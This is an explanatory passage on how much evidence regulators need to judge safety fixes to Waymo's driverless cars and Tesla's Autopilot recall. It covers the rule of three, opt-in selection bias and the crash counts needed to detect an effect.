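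To return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The DMV has given no timetable, and the reported conditions don't include a failure rate. If the cars met 300 closures and entered none, the rule of three would put the rate at which they enter closures below 1% with about 95% confidence. Meeting 3,000 without entering any would put it below 0.1%. Even that may not be good enough, because a fleet that met 1,000 closures a week and entered 0.1% of them would still drive into about one a week.

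Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it could deliberately send those cars past closures. But driving past the same closure 100 times would provide much less evidence than driving past 100 different closures once each. The specialists will also take over partway through some mistakes, so Waymo would have to decide in advance which takeovers count as failures.

### Tesla's Autopilot

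Waymo can update or park its cars as it likes because it owns them, but Tesla's cars belong to customers, who also supervise the driving. That supervision makes the effect of a fix harder to measure. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a role. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out an update with more prominent warnings and additional checks on drivers' attention.

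NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, into Tesla's Autopilot recall in April 2024 because of crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests of the remedy. It also noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it. The following month, it told Tesla it had identified 20 crashes in updated cars that might have involved Autopilot.

Investigators can't tell from twenty crashes among two million cars whether the update helped unless they know how far those cars drove with Autopilot on and how often similar crashes happened before the update. The count is also incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla learned mostly of crashes in which an airbag deployed, which are only about 18% of the crashes reported to police.

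The optional part of the remedy is especially hard to evaluate. Suppose careful drivers crash once in 10 million miles and careless ones twice, and only the careful ones opt in. Cars using the new setting will then have half the crash rate of the others, even if the setting does nothing. Medical researchers avoid this error by comparing everyone who was offered a treatment with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they took it. For Tesla, this would mean comparing cars that had received the update with cars still waiting for it, whether or not their owners opted in.

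That comparison is fair but requires far more data. If drivers who opt in account for 30% of the crashes, and the setting halves their crash rate, total crashes fall by only 15%. With equal exposure in both groups, detecting this drop with 80% probability takes about 940 crashes, compared with about 55 if the update halved everyone's rate.

NHTSA can also test a remedy like this directly by having a driver on a closed track look away from the road and recording how soon the car reacts. This shows whether the warnings work as designed, but not how drivers respond after hearing them every day for a year. In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autopilot's steering feature with new cars in the United States, but drivers of the recalled cars can still use it.
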